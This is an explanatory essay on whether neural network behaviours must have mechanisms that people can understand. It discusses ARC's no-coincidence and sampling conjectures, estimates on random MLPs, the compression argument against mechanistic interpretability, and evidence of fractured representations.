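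Some of this was bound to happen, because networks that behave identically can be wired in many ways. The more useful question is how detailed a description can be and still hold for the next network. For modular addition, the answer depends on the network's design. It is fairly safe to predict that a circular network with ordinary attention and modest width will use the Clock, but that prediction is less safe for a wider network or one with weaker attention.

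A researcher studying a new language model can therefore use a published circuit as a guide to what functions to look for, but must search again for the heads that perform them. For indirect objects, these are heads that copy names and heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. The mixed results for GPT-2 medium suggest that even this approach might not work.

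## Must a reliable behaviour have a mechanism that people can understand?

ARC could not fully explain a trained network with 432 parameters, and attribution graphs gave Anthropic's team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Failures like these come from weak tools if every reliable behaviour has an explanation that somebody could find. But if some behaviours have no such explanation, or only one far too long for a person to follow, some of the failures come from the networks themselves, and better tools will not remove them.

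### The no-coincidence principle

The most general argument that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that there is a reason for any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics. Suppose 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent. By Gowers's principle, something about π would explain this, even if nobody could prove it.

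A real case of this kind is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians can say roughly why, but they can prove this only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproven.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies the idea to neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a network with random weights. This is too unlikely to be luck, so something in the network's structure should explain it.

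The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC restated it for reversible circuits of logic gates, in which each gate's output determines its input. A circuit turns a string of 3*n* zeros and ones into a string of the same length. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of them has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so

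chance that none does ≈ (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With *n* = 5, about 32 of the 1,024 inputs should give a matching output, and the chance that none does is less than one in 70 trillion. Some circuits never produce a match anyway. For example, it is easy to see why a circuit that flips every bit never does, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a written explanation, and that meets two conditions:

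- For every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation whose length is at most a polynomial in the circuit's size.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation at all.

If the second condition required 100 percent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The weaker requirement makes the conjecture more plausible but less informative. Hilton explains that the program only has to spot that the circuit is non-random in a way that could give it the property. It could begin by counting the gates of each type and flagging any circuit with an unusual mix as possibly structured. ARC concedes that an accepted explanation might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture could therefore be true even if we learned little from the explanations about why a circuit has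 the property.

Nobody seems to have proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, say a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. They propose a version for neural networks with random weights, in which the coincidence is that none of a chosen set of inputs makes every output negative. This is only a coincidence if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They show that wide, deep networks meet this condition when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Ordinary ReLU fails because it is never negative, but subtracting a constant from it fixes this.

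A reason also doesn't have to be a mechanism. Suppose a program generates random networks until one correctly answers 20 yes-or-no questions, which takes about a million tries. The search is the reason for that network's success, and there may be nothing more to find in its weights. But the network would do no better than chance on new questions. If a trained network answers thousands of new questions correctly, luck in the selection cannot explain it, so the principle is more persuasive in that case.

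### Matching random sampling

ARC's more recent conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is about estimating a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on *N* random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by *N*. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that someone who reasons from the weights can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation.

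The full conjecture is that every network design has an estimating procedure, and every setting of the weights has an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given that explanation, the procedure must match sampling's accuracy in about the same time. It must do so on average over many random questions about the network, because the explanation could otherwise contain the answer to a single question.

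The procedure must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means it may never assume that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose there is no reason to expect the network's average output to be anything other than 0. The procedure then tries 100 of an enormous number of inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic procedure would count those 100 inputs, assume that the rest average 0, and give an estimate close to 0. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

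An explanation might exist that nobody can find. Most cryptographers believe that any program could be scrambled so thoroughly that a reader of the finished code could not feasibly learn anything beyond what it outputs for each input. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts that analysing a network scrambled this way would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. A second version of its conjecture requires another procedure to find the explanation during training, in roughly the time training takes.

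Ordinary training isn't designed to obscure a network's mechanisms, and the published circuits show that it doesn't always do so by accident. The cryptographic argument rules out a method that can explain every possible network from its weights alone, but it doesn't show that typical networks are unreadable.

### The result on wide random networks

In May 2026 ARC published a case in which mechanistic estimates beat sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied MLPs with random weights. They used each network's weights to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

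A single ReLU neuron shows how this is possible. If its input follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives the average directly, whereas sampling would need about 21,000 runs for a typical error of 1 percent. In a whole network, the method tracks the means, variances and correlations of the activations, and several measures of how far they depart from a normal distribution. It calculates how these quantities change at each layer, up to the output.

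The researchers proved that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and equal computation, the squared error of the best versions of the method was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most quantities did worse than sampling.

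The method estimated the probability of rare outcomes especially well. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it kept its typical error below 30 percent for outcomes with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such outcome.

This is weak evidence about trained networks, because the method relies on the weights being random. A neuron that adds up many small, unrelated contributions has activations close to a normal distribution, so a few summary numbers describe them well. Training makes the contributions related. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular departures from the normal distribution can then become much more important, and that the method would need information about which ones to track. A random network also has no learned behaviour to explain, so predicting one doesn't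 show that researchers can find the structure in a network that has learned some, which is what the dispute is about.

ARC compares its programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and each step of training is an inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls even the work on random networks incomplete and invites the public to improve on it for networks with eight hidden layers. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the trained network with 432 parameters.

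### Explanations too long for a person

Even if both conjectures are true, people might not be able to understand a large network. ARC expects networks to contain structures far too complicated for people to understand fully. It wants an algorithm to use the explanation, which could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. A person reading one number a second would need about 250 years to read an explanation that had one number for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model.

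Lookup tables show why a reliable behaviour may have no short explanation. One table with a million entries might contain the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, and another of the same size might contain random digits. A machine that looks up entries is perfectly reliable with either table, and anyone can follow its steps. But the rule for multiplication could replace the first table, while no such rule exists for the second.

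ARC gives a similar example of a circuit that takes 100 bits but whose output depends only on the first ten. The output happens to be 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. An explanation would include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49 percent, which ARC regards as unexplainable randomness. The estimating procedure would have to check the combinations to find that figure.

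A network can behave reliably even when no simple rule describes what it does. Suppose someone tosses a coin to label each of 10,000 photographs "cat" or "dog", then trains a network until it gives every label correctly. The network is reliable because training stored the labels in its weights. A researcher might discover how, perhaps by finding that each neuron recognises a few of the photographs. But there is almost certainly no rule for which photographs count as cats that is much shorter than the list of labels itself. The list takes 10,000 bits, and fewer than one in 1,000 of the possible sets of labels can be described in less than 9,990.

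Language models have to store many facts that are nearly arbitrary. Nothing about Texas implies that its capital is Austin rather than Houston. Neel Nanda and his colleagues could not explain how a Pythia model looks up an athlete's sport, perhaps partly because no description of which athletes play which sports is much shorter than the full list.

### The argument from compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that most of what a large model does has no explanation short enough for a person to understand. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, the model could probably be orders of magnitude smaller too. They quote Geoffrey Hinton,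 one of the pioneers of neural networks, as saying that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

The argument works well against the idea that a whole model has a short explanation, but few people expect one. It is weaker against short explanations of single behaviours. A model could have a one-kilobyte paragraph explaining each of a billion behaviours and still not be compressible as a whole, because those paragraphs would fill a terabyte. Some small networks also have far more weights than they need. For example, the transformer that adds on a circle has a much shorter description than its list of weights.

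Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule works, and that a short explanation leaves these cases out even though the risks often lie there. The results from Anthropic's one-layer model fit this view, since researchers needed a dictionary 32 times as large to recover most of what the first one had missed. But the extra features might belong to the network, or the autoencoder might be splitting simple features into many pieces.

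Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed, such as maps meant to show which parts of an image matter to a network, which barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. These failures don't help to decide between the two explanations, since bad tools would produce them whether or not the networks were understandable. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think that understanding is impossible. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. That could make models easier to predict and control without identifying a mechanism, which requires finding its parts and steps.

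### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce a messy "fractured entangled representation" even when a tidy solution exists. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They compare such a representation to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many files with slight changes.

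Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. People bred these networks on a website called Picbreeder by choosing the pictures they liked, and a program made random changes to the chosen networks. One of these networks draws a skull. The researchers converted it into a standard layered network, gave a copy random weights, and trained it in the usual way until it drew the same skull.

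Each neuron's activations over all the pixels also form a picture, so the researchers could see every step of both computations. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry seemed to be missing from all 12 layers before the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

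Single neurons in the trained network could look messy even if the network is just as orderly as the bred one, because its features could be directions across many neurons. To check this, the researchers tried another set of directions and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fractured, while the bred one still varied in meaningful ways.

This is good evidence that two networks can behave identically while only one has a mechanism that people find easy to follow, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The researchers chose the skull as their main example from thousands of pictures that people had bred, and examined two others in similar depth. Training also covered every pixel, so the trained network never had to handle a new input and gained nothing from representing the symmetry once instead of twice.

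Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different algorithms for the two sums. It might instead have used one algorithm that the mention of animals interfered with, which would be entanglement without fracture. They add that such errors may disappear in larger models while the fracture remains, so only inspecting a model's internals could show whether it is fractured.

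Evidence from other models is mixed. The Othello network looks fractured because it has separate rules for different squares. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated circuits that seemed to copy rare and common words separately, they found mostly one shared mechanism.

### Simple functions and better tools

A bias in training towards simple solutions would only partly answer this pessimism, because a simple function can have a complicated mechanism. Weight decay favoured a simple solution in the network that adds on a circle, and Dunbar and Aaronson cite several studies suggesting that ReLU networks are biased towards simple functions. But the two skull networks compute the same function, and training produced the messier mechanism. A bias towards simple functions makes it more likely that a person can state *what* a network does, but helps only indirectly with explaining *how* it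 does it.

The other reply is that people have often called something unreadable because they looked at it in the wrong way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI models had found patterns in DNA and protein data that people struggled to understand, and that recent papers showed interpretability could help. A clearer case is the network that adds up the last five numbers. Michaud and colleagues could turn it into a readable program only after rewriting its weights in a simpler form, though its mechanism was just as simple before the rewrite.

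This reply is a fair warning against giving up early, but people can use it to excuse any number of failures by saying that the right tool does not exist yet. It is useful only if we have some idea of what would count against it.

### Observations that would favour each side

Planted mechanisms, which would serve as controls in measuring a success rate, could also help explain why researchers fail to find mechanisms for some behaviours. If researchers found most of the short mechanisms planted in large, untidy networks but explained few behaviours in ordinary ones, this would suggest that many of the unexplained behaviours have no short mechanism. If they missed the planted mechanisms just as often, the problem would be the tools.

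The best evidence for ARC's broader claim would be an estimate that matches sampling on trained networks, first on the 432-parameter one and then on larger ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag". If the circuit conjecture turned out to be false, ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Neither a matching estimate nor a true conjecture would show that people could read the explanations.

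To test whether a skill is split across several mechanisms, researchers could take one skill, such as adding small numbers, and find the parts a language model uses for it in sums about money, animals and dates. If disabling the parts found for money also ruined the sums about animals and dates, while leaving other abilities intact, the model would have one mechanism for addition. If it ruined only the sums about money, the model would have several. Backup parts could hide the damage, so the researchers would also need to patch intermediate results from one kind of sum into another.

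Researchers could test the argument from compression by choosing a network and a behaviour, and recording how long an explanation has to be to reach 80, 90 and 99 percent accuracy on new inputs. If the length rose steeply with accuracy whichever method they used, that would support Hendrycks and Hiscott. If each new method gave a shorter explanation of the same network at the same accuracy, as rewriting the weights did for the sum of five numbers, the earlier explanations would have been long because of the tools.
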